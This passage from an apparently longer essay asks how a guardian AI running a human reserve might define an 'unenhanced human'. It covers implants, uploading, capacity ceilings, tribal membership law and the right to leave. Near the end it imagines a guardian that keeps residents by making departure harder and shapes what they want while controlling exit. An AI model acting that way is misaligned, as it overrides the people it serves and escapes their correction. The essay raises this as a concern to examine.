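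Philosophers have argued over versions of this story since at least 1980, when Zenon Pylyshyn published one, and Moravec made it famous in *Mind Children* (1988). Defenders of uploading reason that if no single replacement ends her life, the whole series doesn't either, so the uncle could survive if he changed slowly enough. David Chalmers added that if her consciousness faded along the way, she would be badly mistaken about her own mind while reasoning perfectly well about everything else, which he found hard to believe. John Searle thought this was possible, and imagined a patient whose inner life shrinks to nothing while their body goes on saying that all is well. The defenders' reasoning also faces a logical objection, because steps too small to matter on their own can add up to a change that does, just as a man can go bald even though losing any one hair doesn't make him bald.

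The guardian has a problem whoever is right. If the mother belongs with no neurons replaced and does not belong with all 86 billion replaced, there must be some number *k* such that she belongs after *k* replacements but not after *k* + 1. Replacing that one additional neuron would make her lose her home, and no fact about the neuron explains why.

Drawing the line at half of a person's neurons would have odd results. About 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which mostly helps to coordinate movement, and only about 16 billion are in the cortex, which language and planning depend on. The mother could therefore replace her entire cortex and still be more than four-fifths biological, while a patient who lost the cerebellum to disease and received an artificial one would be excluded. Weighting neurons by importance would help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

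Lawyers reasonably reply that arbitrary lines are common and often useful. People don't suddenly become wise enough to vote when they turn eighteen, for example. In a 1928 dissent, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law has to fix a point between night and day, or childhood and maturity. Any exact point will look arbitrary, but he thought courts should accept it unless it was very wide of any reasonable mark. A sharp line lets people know in advance where they stand. It also stops officials from judging each case by whom they like, which matters more under a guardian that no one can overrule.

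So a limit on artificial neurons can be defensible even if a slightly different one would have done as well. The harder problem is that the mother would lose her home permanently, whereas a seventeen-year-old who cannot vote has only to wait a year, and a legislature can lower the age. Founders could make the limit less harsh by requiring the guardian to warn residents long before they reached it, and to readmit anyone who had the chips removed. They would also have to decide what to do about illness. If the rule measured the artificial *share* of a brain, a dementia patient with a few implants would move closer to expulsion as their own cells died.

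### Treatment and enhancement

Most people would probably suggest the treatment rule first, and it depends on a theory of disease. In the best-known theory, from the 1970s, the philosopher Christopher Boorse held that a person is healthy when each part of the body contributes to survival and reproduction at least as efficiently as is typical for humans of the same age and sex. A disease lowers some part's efficiency below that level. Norman Daniels built on this in *Just Health Care* (1985), arguing that people have a special claim to medicine because normal functioning protects their fair share of opportunities. On this view, treatment restores or maintains normal function, and enhancement goes beyond it.

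Blackford (2021) points out in *Destiny and Desire* that an enhancement may still leave a person within the normal range. If the mother had a poor but healthy memory and her implant made it average, she would be enhanced, while a neighbour with a brilliant natural memory would not be.

A standard example, which Daniels discussed, involves two boys who will both be about 160 centimetres tall as adults. One has a brain tumour that stops him producing growth hormone. The other has short parents. They face the same disadvantages, and the same injections would help them both, but only the first boy is ill. In ordinary life, an insurer may therefore pay for only the first boy's injections. In a reserve with a treatment rule, the second boy would lose his right to live there if he had the injections.

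Vaccines are a harder case because they give healthy people a resistance they did not have before. Blackford suggests that vaccination may be neither therapy nor enhancement, and says the same of abortion and the contraceptive pill. A rule that permitted only treatment would therefore exclude most people from the reserve.

The obvious fix is to allow prevention as well, as the closest legal text does. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on biomedicine, permits changes to the human genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes", and only if they do not aim to alter the genomes of descendants. *Germline engineering and human rights* notes that the second condition applies even when parents want to spare a child a lethal disease. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe counted thirty member states bound by the article. The article covers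 only the genome, not vaccines or implants, but founders could borrow its wording.

A definition of an unenhanced human that allows preventive interventions might allow too much, because many enhancements could count as prevention. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. His purpose was preventive, but most people with healthy immune systems lack that resistance. An implant that sharpened attention could prevent car crashes, and higher intelligence might prevent many kinds of harm.

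Whether a drug that reverses ageing counts as an enhancement depends on the comparison group. Boorse compares people with others of their own age, so an eighty-year-old with a typical eighty-year-old heart is healthy, and a drug that gave her the heart of a thirty-year-old would be an enhancement. If the guardian compared her with adults in general, she would be ill and the drug would be treatment. Blackford reports that biomedical scientists increasingly see ageing as a disease, while many writers on enhancement treat longer life as a central example of enhancement. A guardian that agreed with those writers and forbade the drug could still not stop doctors from treating heart disease, cancer and dementia one at a time, even if those treatments together added as many years as the drug.

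People also disagree about what counts as an illness. Many Deaf people regard deafness as a difference rather than a disorder. If the guardian accepted their view, a cochlear implant would count as an enhancement, and a resident who chose to get one would have to leave. If the uncle had terminal cancer, uploading might be the only treatment that could save him. The rule would then let him in as an upload, the kind of mind the founders most wanted to keep out.

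### The ceiling in numbers

A capacity ceiling avoids all questions about motives. Nicholas Agar, whom Blackford quotes, is the philosopher who comes closest to defending one. He endorses moderate enhancement, to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", and rejects radical enhancement, to levels that greatly exceed it. His examples of the top of the range are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who died at 122. Moravec's "broad human bounds" are a similar limit.

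Agar argues against obvious cases of radical enhancement, and Blackford likewise sets aside borderline cases, such as a drug that lets someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds. A guardian of the reserve would have to decide borderline cases, so it would need a numerical limit.

Suppose the trait follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the founders set the ceiling two standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the mean. On an IQ test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the ceiling would be 130. The proportion of people above a ceiling set *z* standard deviations above the mean is 1 − Φ(*z*), where Φ(*z*) is the proportion below it. For *z* = 2 this is 2.28 per cent. In a population of 8 billion, the rule would exclude about 182 million unenhanced people.

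If the mean rises by one standard deviation and the ceiling stays fixed, the ceiling is then only one standard deviation above average, and 15.9 per cent of people (1 − Φ(1)), or about 1.27 billion, exceed it. This could happen without any enhancement. The psychologist James Flynn found that average IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, which adds up to a full standard deviation in fifty years. Better schooling and nutrition may explain much of the rise. At that rate, a ceiling fixed in 1950 would have excluded almost a sixth of the founders' grandchildren fifty years later.

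Setting ceilings on several traits excludes more people than setting a ceiling on just one. If the guardian tested ten unrelated traits, each with a limit at two standard deviations above the mean, about one person in five would exceed at least one limit. The figure would be lower if the traits tended to occur together.

A higher ceiling wrongs fewer people but leaves more room for enhancement:

| Ceiling above the mean | Unenhanced people excluded, of 8 billion | How far an average person could rise and still stay, in IQ points |
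|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 182 million | 30 |
| 3 | 10.8 million | 45 |
| 4 | 253,000 | 60 |
| 5 | 2,300 | 75 |
| 6 | 8 | 90 |

The last rows are only illustrative, because real traits seldom follow the bell curve that far out and no IQ test can measure such scores. Any measure would still involve the same trade-off. At six standard deviations, the rule excludes almost nobody by mistake, but it would also allow a population in which everyone was cleverer than Einstein.

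Founders could instead tie the ceiling to the current average. It would then exclude 2.3 per cent of every generation, however ordinary they were, and would tend to tighten, because removing the top 2.3 per cent slightly lowers the average and narrows the spread. If the guardian recalculated the limit for those who remained, it would drop from 2 to about 1.83 of the original standard deviations, and 88 million people who had passed the first time would fail. Mostaque describes tests of racial purity that tighten in the same way, and calls capability thresholds "the purest dial".

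The ceiling also does not keep out uploads. If the aunt's computer ran her at ordinary human speed, she would be no cleverer than before and would pass every test. The founders feared a million such minds, and a limit on what each one can do would not prevent that.

### A list of names

The register, which the first promise in *Sanctuary for Humans* implies, needs no theory of human nature and includes every patient in the test cases. But it leaves out everyone born later, so founders would have to combine it with another rule for children.

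A list also has to match the people it describes. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about 150 million children under five had never had their births registered, and a guardian working from official records would leave them out. Uploading creates the opposite problem. If a scan copied the uncle's brain without destroying it, a man and a program would both answer to his name and remember his childhood, but the register would have one entry for both.

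### How the rules perform

| Rule | Father | Mother | Daughter | Vaccinated person | Cochlear implant user | Patient with edited blood cells | Upload | Clear mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | In, if new mutations are tolerated | In | In by her DNA, out by her history | In | In | Out on a strict reading | Out | Expels the patient; a literal version expels nearly everyone |
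| Descent | In | In | In | In | In | In | In if the person survives, unless copyability disqualifies them | May admit uploads |
| Biological brain | In | Out if the implant's storage counts as thinking | In | In | In, if carrying signals isn't thinking | In | Out | None, if "thinking" has a good definition |
| Capacity ceiling | In, unless he is gifted | In below the limit | In below the limit | In | In | In | In at human speed | Expels gifted people; admits uploads |
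| Treatment only | In | Depends on its purpose | Depends on its purpose | Out, unless prevention counts | In, if deafness is an illness | In | In if the person was dying | Expels vaccinated people; may admit uploads |
| Register | In | In | In if born in time | In | In | In | In if the person survives | Expels everyone born later; may admit uploads |

A rule requiring both human descent and a biological brain would keep the father and all three medical cases, and it would exclude uploads even in copy-proof machines. But it would also admit enhanced biological humans, such as someone whose doctors had grown them extra brain tissue that made them ten times as clever as their neighbours. Founders could exclude such people by adding a ceiling on ability far above any human record, but this would let everyone enhance themselves up to it.

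### Which cases are already real

Brain implants have reached ordinary medicine, at least in China. The Chinese regulator approved Neuracle Technology's NEO system on 13 March 2026. Chu calls it the world's first invasive brain-computer interface approved for clinical use in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*. The first commercial operation took place on 13 July in Shanghai. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) reports that the patient had impaired hand function after a car accident ten years earlier. The implant sits outside the brain's protective membrane, where it reads signals and uses them to control a device that helps the hand move. By early December, about 120 people in China had lived with brain-computer implants for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum*.

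Neuralink's brain implant is still investigational, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The company said in November that US regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application for approval, and that more than thirty people had taken part in its work. Seven of them had their operations in London in late 2025. That study aims to make paralysed people more independent, according to UCLH's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

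All of these implants treat an injury or illness, and none stores memories. A guardian that began work today would meet many people like the cochlear implant user and nobody like the mother. But the same hardware could be used for treatment or enhancement, so a guardian applying a treatment rule would soon have to consider why each person had it.

Children like the daughter already exist. He Jiankui's experiments led to three births, and scientists have openly resumed research on embryos. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a study in which scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, when a change can reach every cell of the later body. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York startup, is using cells to test its method of repairing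 disease genes and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Nobody has uploaded a human, and the most advanced work involves flies. In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a software copy of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model has 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when they pass a threshold. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* has since announced a complete map of the male fly's brain. The human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as Eon's model.

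A Stanford project is attempting a "digital twin" of the human brain by a different route, training a model on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) says that questions remain about whether it is feasible or useful. For the aunt to come home, such a twin would have to meet the standard in IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026), which is to recreate one particular brain and keep its ability to learn and adapt. Eon's fly does not meet this standard even for a fly, because the connections in the model never change and so it cannot form a memory. A human upload built the same way would forget the start of a conversation with its family before the conversation ended.

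## What membership by descent has done in law

Of the six rules, descent has the longest record on reserved land. Many Native American tribes in the United States and First Nations in Canada define their members by a list of people alive on a certain date and a rule for everyone born later, much as the founders of a human reserve might if they began with a register. Land, votes and health care can depend on the rule for those born later, and families have gone to court over it. The statutes use the word "Indian", which appears here only as a legal term.

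### A woman who could not go home

Sandra Lovelace grew up on the Tobique Reserve in New Brunswick as a registered Maliseet Indian. In May 1970 she married a man who was not Indian, and section 12(1)(b) of Canada's Indian Act took away her status. An Indian man who married a non-Indian woman kept his status, and his wife gained it. When Lovelace's marriage broke up, she went back to Tobique with her children but no longer had a right to live there.

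In *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), Lovelace told the UN Human Rights Committee that she had lost other things too, including the right to inherit her parents' land on the reserve and to be buried there. She stayed on the reserve, at times in her parents' house. The band council, the reserve's local government, did not evict her, but it refused her a new house because registered Indians had priority. According to her side, she could remain only because supporters had threatened to fight anyone who tried to remove her.

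Canada defended the rule partly by arguing that if a group has its own land and privileges, somebody has to define the group. The founders of a human reserve would recognise this argument. Lawmakers in 1869 had believed that non-Indian husbands threatened reserve land more than non-Indian wives did. The government admitted that the rule needed reform, but said it could not act quickly because Indians disagreed about equal rights.

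The committee accepted that Canada needed a definition but held that Lovelace belonged to the Maliseet minority whatever her status under the Act. In its view, people normally belong if they grew up on a reserve, have kept their ties with the community and want to keep them. A law that bars such a person from living there needs a "reasonable and objective justification", and the committee found none. Lovelace had been away for only a few years, her marriage was over, and the tribe could keep its identity if she came back. No such community existed elsewhere, so the law interfered with her access to her own language and culture, which Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects for members of minorities.

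The ruling was narrow. The covenant took effect for Canada only in 1976, six years after the wedding, so the committee did not decide whether the original loss of status was sex discrimination. One member, Nejib Bouziri, would have found breaches of the articles on discrimination too. The committee also gave weight to the end of the marriage, so it is unclear whether a woman still married to an outsider would have won.

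The uploaded aunt in the invented family could pass the first part of the committee's test, because she belongs if she survived uploading, grew up in the reserve and has kept her ties with her relatives. The second part is harder for her. One divorced woman living in her parents' house did not endanger the Maliseet, but the founders of a reserve would argue that a mind able to copy itself endangers everyone inside.

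The committee's views do not bind governments, but this decision helped change the law. The Government of Canada's *Response of Canada to the views of the Human Rights Committee* (1983) promised to remove sex discrimination from the Act, and noted considerable controversy among Indian people over how to define status. Parliament passed the reform, Bill C-31, in 1985. It allowed women like Lovelace to regain their status, and more than a hundred thousand people eventually gained or regained it. The bill also created the second-generation cut-off, a rule that now excludes many grandchildren of people who married out.

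### Children excluded through their mother

Julia Martinez belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico that is more than six hundred years old. In 1941 she married a Navajo man, and they raised their children on the reservation. Santa Clara Pueblo's constitution of 1935 had let the council adopt the children of mixed marriages as members, but in 1939 the council passed an ordinance that replaced this with a fixed rule. If a man of the tribe married outside it, his children were members, but if a woman did, hers were not. A woman's husband could not get around the rule by joining the tribe, because the ordinance barred naturalisation "under any circumstances".

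The Martinez children spoke Tewa, the Pueblo's language, and took part in the Pueblo's life. The trial court found that children like them were, for all practical purposes, culturally Santa Claran. Yet they could not vote in tribal elections or hold secular office, and after their mother's death they would have no right to inherit her home or stay on the reservation.

Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribes to give everyone the equal protection of their laws. The trial court upheld the ordinance. An appeals court struck it down, partly because it was recent and poorly identified who was culturally Santa Claran. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without ruling on whether the ordinance was fair. Justice Thurgood Marshall's majority opinion held that tribes were immune from such lawsuits, and that Congress had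 let federal courts enforce the Act only through habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging a detention. Other complaints had to go to the tribe's own institutions. The Santa Clara council held judicial power, so Martinez would have had to appeal to the body that had passed the ordinance.

The ordinance stayed in force for another 36 years, until the Pueblo repealed it without a court order. Members had voted overwhelmingly for a new policy, according to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012). Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title 4 Tribal Membership Chapters 25 26* (2025) dates the repeal to 18 December 2014.

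By then the rule was 75 years old, and a child excluded in the 1940s could have grandchildren who were also excluded. Santa Clara Pueblo's *Tribal Enrollment Code* (2026) therefore has a provision for applicants who can trace their descent from an enrolled member, but whose family the old rules excluded in every generation since. Parents can apply together with their minor children. If a guardian corrected a mistake after 75 years, some of the people it had wronged would be dead, and it would need a similar provision for their descendants.

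### The Cherokee Freedmen

Some Cherokees held Black people in slavery until the American Civil War. In an 1866 treaty with the United States, the Cherokee Nation agreed that the people it had freed, known as Freedmen, and their descendants would have all the rights of native Cherokees. Around 1900, federal officials drew up the lists that the Nation still uses to trace citizenship. They put Freedmen on a separate list from "Cherokees by blood", even though some Freedmen had Cherokee ancestors.

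In 2007 about 77 per cent of voters in a Cherokee referendum approved a constitutional amendment that required citizens to have an ancestor on one of the "by blood" lists. About 2,800 descendants of Freedmen lost their citizenship. After a decade of litigation, Thomas Hogan, a federal judge in Washington, ruled in *Cherokee Nation v. Nash* (2017) that the treaty gave the descendants the same right to citizenship as other Cherokees. The Nation could still change its citizenship rules, but it had to apply them equally to both groups. Its leaders accepted the ruling, and in 2021 its own Supreme Court struck the words "by blood" from the constitution.

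The Freedmen had two advantages over Martinez. They could rely on a treaty promise that named them, while she had only a general guarantee of equal protection. The Nation had also asked a federal court to interpret the treaty, so its immunity from lawsuits did not block the case. Founders who worried about a particular group, such as edited children, could name that group in the reserve's founding document. But the Freedmen also needed a court that could make the Nation keep its promise, and no court could force a guardian to keep one.

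### Two rules, three marriages

Blood quantum is the fraction of a person's ancestry that officials trace to a tribe. A child's fraction is the average of the parents' fractions. If a founding member counts as 1 and an outsider as 0, their child's fraction is one-half. If each later generation also marries outsiders, the fraction halves each time. Some tribes, including the Navajo Nation, require at least one-quarter for membership.

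Canada's second-generation cut-off relies on two classes of registered people rather than on fractions. The classes date from 1985 and are called 6(1) and 6(2), after parts of section 6 of the Indian Act. As First Peoples Law's *Bill S-2* (2026) explains, someone with 6(1) status passes status to their children whoever the other parent is. Someone with 6(2) status can do so only if the other parent is registered too. A child with one 6(1) parent and one unregistered parent gets 6(2) status.

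| Person | Blood quantum | Under a one-quarter rule | Under Canada's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding member | 1 | Member | 6(1) status |
| Child of the first outside marriage | 1/2 | Member | 6(2) status |
| Grandchild, after a second | 1/4 | Member | No status |
| Great-grandchild, after a third | 1/8 | Not a member | No status |

Canada's rule excludes this family one generation sooner, but it is also easier to recover from. Any child of two registered parents has 6(1) status, even if both parents have only 6(2), so the family is back where it started. Under blood quantum, by contrast, two parents with one-quarter each have children who also have one-quarter, and if those children marry outside the group, their own children lose membership.

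Blood quantum rules can exclude even someone whose ancestors all belonged to tribes. If a woman's eight great-grandparents came from eight different tribes, and each tribe counted only its own blood, she would have one-eighth in each and fail a one-quarter rule in all eight.

### Where Bill S-2 stands

A bill that could end the Canadian cut-off was still in a House of Commons committee in late October 2026. The government introduced Bill S-2 in May 2025 after a court challenge, with the narrower aim of restoring status to about 3,500 people. paNOW's *Opposition parties back changes to status rules in Indian Act* (2026) explains that their ancestors had lost status before 1985 under a law that made them give it up if they wanted, for example, to vote in federal elections.

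The Senate then went much further, passing a version on 4 December 2025 with an amendment from Senator Paul Prosper that would give status to any child with one registered parent. *Proposed changes to second generation cut-off are in Liberals’ hands* (Bulowski, 2026) points out that Canadian citizenship passes to children in the same way. The bill would also let women whom the law had moved to their husband's band rejoin the band they were born into, and let people take their own names off the register.

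All four opposition parties support the wider bill, and Prosper claims the backing of some 500 First Nations (Passafiume, 2026, *Senator, MP, advocate call on Ottawa to pass Indian Act status law*). The governing Liberals agree that the cut-off should end but want to consult First Nations first. Indigenous Services Canada argues that ending it will make more people eligible and put pressure on the Nations that manage their membership. The department also thinks the Act makes it too hard for Nations to take control of their membership lists, and wants to solve both problems together. In July the minister, Mandy Gull-Masty, promised to push for separate legislation by the end of 2026 (Murray, 2026, *ISC Minister Pushing to curb Second-Generation Cut-Off Legislation*).

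On 22 October, Liberal members of the committee voted down an attempt to move on to examining the bill's clauses. *Carney Government Regresses on Women's Rights* (2026), a news release from the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs, which supports the amended bill, notes that the committee set no date for returning to the bill. Four days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that ministers would work with First Nations to move beyond the Indian Act altogether, according to The Canadian Press' *PM Carney says it’s time to move beyond Indian Act* (2026). The next day, he said that this might not mean abolishing the Act.

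The government has a legal duty to consult, but Canada also cited consultation in 1980, when it told the UN committee not to expect quick reform. Delay harms the families involved. Grace Blake, a Gwichya Gwich'in delegate whom Bulowski quotes, says that a child without status can lose health benefits, school funding and a place on the band list. Applicants who are refused now can at least reapply if the law changes, according to Indigenous Services Canada's *Bill S-2, An Act to amend the Indian Act (new registration entitlements)*.

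### One parent or two

Whether a group requires one member parent or two can greatly affect its size over time. Suppose a group has 200 members, of whom 40 have partners outside it and the other 160 form 80 couples. If each of the 120 couples has two children, 160 of the children have two member parents and 80 have one. The next generation has 160 members if both parents must belong, and 240 if one is enough.

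If a share *m* of members have outside partners, the first rule multiplies the group's size by 1 − *m* in each generation, and the second multiplies it by 1 + *m*. Here *m* is 0.2, so after five generations the group is at 0.8⁵ = 33 per cent of its original size under the first rule and 1.2⁵ = 249 per cent under the second. The same assumptions also give results for the Santa Clara ordinance, if men and women marry out in equal numbers, and for Canada's cut-off, if everyone starts with 6(1) status and both classes marry out at the same rate.

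| Rule | Next generation | After five generations | Share of first size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents must be members | 160 | 66 | 33% |
| Father must be a member (Santa Clara, 1939) | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Canada's second-generation cut-off | 240 | 336 | 168% |
| One member parent is enough | 240 | 498 | 249% |

The Santa Clara ordinance keeps the group the same size. That would suit a council with a fixed amount of land and a growing number of mixed marriages. But counting only the children of women members would have the same effect, so the need to limit numbers is no reason to favour men.

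In this example, the group grows under Canada's cut-off, although the rule's opponents regard it as a slow way of eliminating First Nations. With two children per couple, a group under the cut-off grows if fewer than half its members have outside partners and shrinks if more than half do. People in a small community may have to look elsewhere for a partner who isn't a cousin, so the smallest groups are the most likely to cross that threshold.

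Marriage to outsiders can be more common than in the example. Canada told the UN committee that in an average year between 1965 and 1978, 510 Indian women and 448 Indian men married non-Indians, while 1,012 marriages joined two Indians. This means about 32 per cent of the Indians who married had non-Indian spouses. At that rate, after five generations a group would be 14 per cent of its original size under the two-parent rule and about 400 per cent under the one-parent rule.

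The one-parent rule also has a drawback. In the example, each generation inherits the same total amount of founding ancestry but has more people, so the average member's share falls to 40 per cent after five generations. A tribe that defines itself by citizenship, language or kinship may not mind. The Cherokee Nation requires no minimum fraction of Cherokee ancestry and has more than 400,000 citizens.

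### Families with one enhanced parent

Suppose that the 200 members are unenhanced residents of a human reserve, and that 40 of them have enhanced partners. If both parents must be unenhanced, a third of the children born to members in the first generation would not belong. The guardian would have to expel them or let them grow up at home without a secure right to stay, as the Martinez children did. If the same share of members took enhanced partners in every generation, the protected population would fall below one person after 24 generations, or about six hundred years. This one clause would then defeat a founder's promise to keep the land for humans forever, even though every couple had replaced itself and nobody had chosen to leave.

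The two-parent rule is also worse suited to enhancement than to ancestry. A child with one Maliseet parent has half her ancestry from elsewhere, but a child inherits no part of her mother's memory implant. If the mother in the invented family had a second child without any editing, that child could be biologically just like the founders' children, yet the rule would still exclude her.

Edited genes can be inherited, but fractions describe that inheritance badly. If doctors changed one of the daughter's two copies of a gene, each of her children would have an even chance of inheriting the change. A child would either have it or not, so nobody could be one-eighth edited. Fractions would make sense only for someone with hundreds of edits scattered across the genome. If that person and their descendants had children with unedited people, each generation would carry about half as many edits as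 the one before.

A one-parent rule would keep all these children, but it would also admit every child a member had with an enhanced outsider, including those who inherited powerful enhancements. If the founders wanted an unenhanced population, that population could disappear while the membership grew.

Founders could instead examine each child and ignore the parents. This avoids punishing children for an implant they don't have, but it can separate siblings. If the daughter later had two children and only one inherited her edited gene, a strict guardian would send that child away and let the other stay. Descent rules usually treat full siblings alike, which is an advantage. Founders could combine the two approaches by admitting every child with one unenhanced parent unless the child was dangerous to other residents. They would then have to define "dangerous", but they would expel far fewer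 children.

Any of these rules would also change how people behave. The UN committee observed that the Indian Act did not forbid Lovelace to marry, but could lead a woman in her position to live with her fiancé unmarried. In a reserve with a two-parent rule, couples might hide an implant or leave a parent's name off a birth record. The guardian would catch them, so unenhanced residents who wanted their children to have a secure place would have a strong reason to avoid enhanced partners. The rule would gradually separate the two groups even if they lived side by side.

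### The case for letting tribes decide

Tribes have good reasons to control their own membership. The trial judge in the Martinez case called membership rules a means of social self-definition, basic to the tribe's survival. He thought the people of Santa Clara should choose which traditions to keep, because they knew what mattered to them and had to live with the result. Marshall added that federal judges might not understand tribal customs, and that lawsuits in distant courts could be ruinous for poor tribes. The Pueblo had about 1,200 members on its reservation, so even a modest change to its rules could transform it. If an outside government decided who belonged, it could admit enough people to overwhelm a tribe that small, or exclude enough to end it.

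Outside governments have often decided who belongs. Canada's Parliament wrote the rule that excluded Lovelace, and the United States long used fractions of blood to decide who could claim land and benefits. At Ysleta del Sur Pueblo in Texas, a 1987 federal law required new members to have at least one-eighth Tigua blood. The tribe wanted to set its own standard, and Congress amended the law in 2012. Under the U.S. Code's *Tribal membership* (2014), membership now includes anyone of the tribe's blood whom the tribe enrols. According to a Harvard Kennedy School case study, the council prepared for the change by appointing an advisory board that included descendants who could not yet enrol, and by involving the whole community in planning the new rules. Some people feared that without a blood requirement, others might falsely challenge the Pueblo's standing as an Indian tribe.

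But self-government does not guarantee fair treatment. Cherokee voters removed the Freedmen's descendants by a large majority. At Santa Clara, the Martinez children had no vote on the rule that excluded them. Rules that exclude people often deny a vote to those with the best reason to oppose them. A reserve whose guardian accepted amendments from members would have the same defect unless people who had lost their membership, or never had it, could also vote on membership.

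A human reserve would also differ from a tribe, because tribes are peoples with their own languages, governments and claims to land that colonial states took from them. Unenhanced humans have no such shared history, and their reserve might be the first thing they had in common. Unlike ethnicity, enhancement is something adults may choose and can sometimes reverse. It might give them powers that put their neighbours at risk, whereas Julia Martinez gained no such power by marrying a Navajo man. A reserve could therefore have a better reason to exclude some enhanced people than Canada had to exclude Lovelace, though this reason hardly applies to a child who was edited as an embryo and poses no threat.

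According to the tribal argument, the people who live under a membership rule should have authority over it, so the argument would also support a reserve whose residents could amend their own definition of an unenhanced human. A guardian that applied a definition the residents could not change would be closer to the Canadian government of 1869, which decided from outside who was Indian.

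## Arguments over the right to leave, including by uploading

Residents who cannot change a membership rule may still be able to leave the reserve. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an institution that is getting worse can complain until it improves, which he called voice, or go elsewhere, which he called exit. Under a guardian, residents would have very little voice. Some political philosophers think a right of exit would be enough protection on its own. If they are right, a reserve could be legitimate even though its residents did not choose its rules.

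### Communities that anyone can leave

Robert Nozick made the best-known version of this argument in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked readers to imagine that they could create any world they liked and fill it with people. Those people would have the same power, so anyone who disliked the world could create another and move there. If a founder designed a world full of servants, the servants would soon leave. A world would last only if none of its members could imagine another lasting world they would rather live in.

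As a practical equivalent, Nozick proposed a minimal state containing many communities. Each could be as strict as its members liked, provided nobody forced them to stay. He admitted that moving is a burden and that finding out about other communities takes effort. He also foresaw that some communities would keep their members ignorant of alternatives to stop them leaving.

Chandran Kukathas relied even more heavily on exit in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictured a free society as a group of mutually tolerant islands, each with its own authority. An island may govern itself on principles that have nothing to do with freedom, as long as its members can leave. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan 2006) quotes his description of leaving as "the individual's only fundamental right". In *Liberty and the Challenge of Diversity* (2018), Kukathas argues that anyone who stays has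 to accept the terms on offer and cannot ask outsiders to enforce better ones.

Islands could still try to stop people from leaving, so someone has to enforce the right to leave. In Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives that power to a central government called UniGov. Anyone who wants to leave an island can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out. If the neighbours try to stop her or threaten her family, UniGov burns their city. UniGov's capital admits everyone, and a large enough group of dissatisfied people can get a ship to found their own community.

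A guardian AI could do UniGov's job well. It could protect the uncle from relatives who wanted to lock him in the house, and no local council could resist it. Kukathas explains why such power should worry people. He thinks only dispersing power can keep it in check, and that a single great power set up to protect the many may instead make a deal with the few. He also doubts that rulers can produce the kind of citizens they want, and notes that Rousseau had to make his ideal legislator superhuman. A guardian AI might meet that requirement.

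### What leaving does for people who stay

Alexander expects exit to help even the people who never use it. If workers can leave an oppressive island for free, its factory owners will have to treat the remaining workers better or lose them too. This pressure works only when rulers need the people they rule, and a guardian might not. A guardian told by its founders to preserve the population would have a reason to reduce departures, but it could do so by making it harder to leave instead of making life better.

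Kukathas judges a way of life partly by whether the people in it acquiesce. Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, objected that women may acquiesce because they have no power or were raised to believe they deserve no better. In his own example of forced marriage in immigrant families, Kukathas would have the state annul the marriage if the daughter appealed, but otherwise leave the family alone. Okin answered that the family can make it extremely difficult for the daughter to appeal.

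In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, Okin (2002) argued that the women with the most reason to leave are often the least able to, and that this also weakens their position at home, because nobody has to take their threat to leave seriously. According to Cannold's *Multiculturalism and Feminism*, Okin concluded that a liberal state should tolerate a group's discrimination against women only if those women are truly free to leave and build another life elsewhere.

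In *Rights of Exit* (1998), the legal philosopher Leslie Green compares groups with states. Few people would excuse a government that tortured its citizens on the grounds that they could emigrate, so a church or an ethnic group needs a better excuse than that its members are free to leave. Green accepts that people may freely take large risks, but he asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that members need no other rights. For a human reserve the answer is clearly no, because a resident who left would be leaving their country and perhaps their planet. By Green's reasoning, residents would need rights against the guardian even if it let everyone go.

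Kukathas grants these critics that people can lose a great deal by leaving, but he insists that "the magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom" (quoted in Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience*, 2005). Someone who stays to avoid that loss has still made a choice. He also thinks it doesn't matter how people came to want what they want. Norton's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021) retells his example of a Muslim fisherman in Malaysia who knows little of the world beyond his village but has friends, a family, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. Kukathas thinks this man may have an interest in *not* having his beliefs challenged.

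The reply has some force against a meddling guardian. If the guardian could overrule residents whenever it judged that their upbringing had made them content, it could overrule anyone, since everyone had an upbringing. But Kukathas assumes that the fisherman's beliefs come from his parents and neighbours, who have limited power over him and cannot lock him in. In a reserve, the same guardian might both shape what residents want and control the exit. Kukathas's own warning about undivided power is then a reason not to accept residents' wishes without asking how they were formed.

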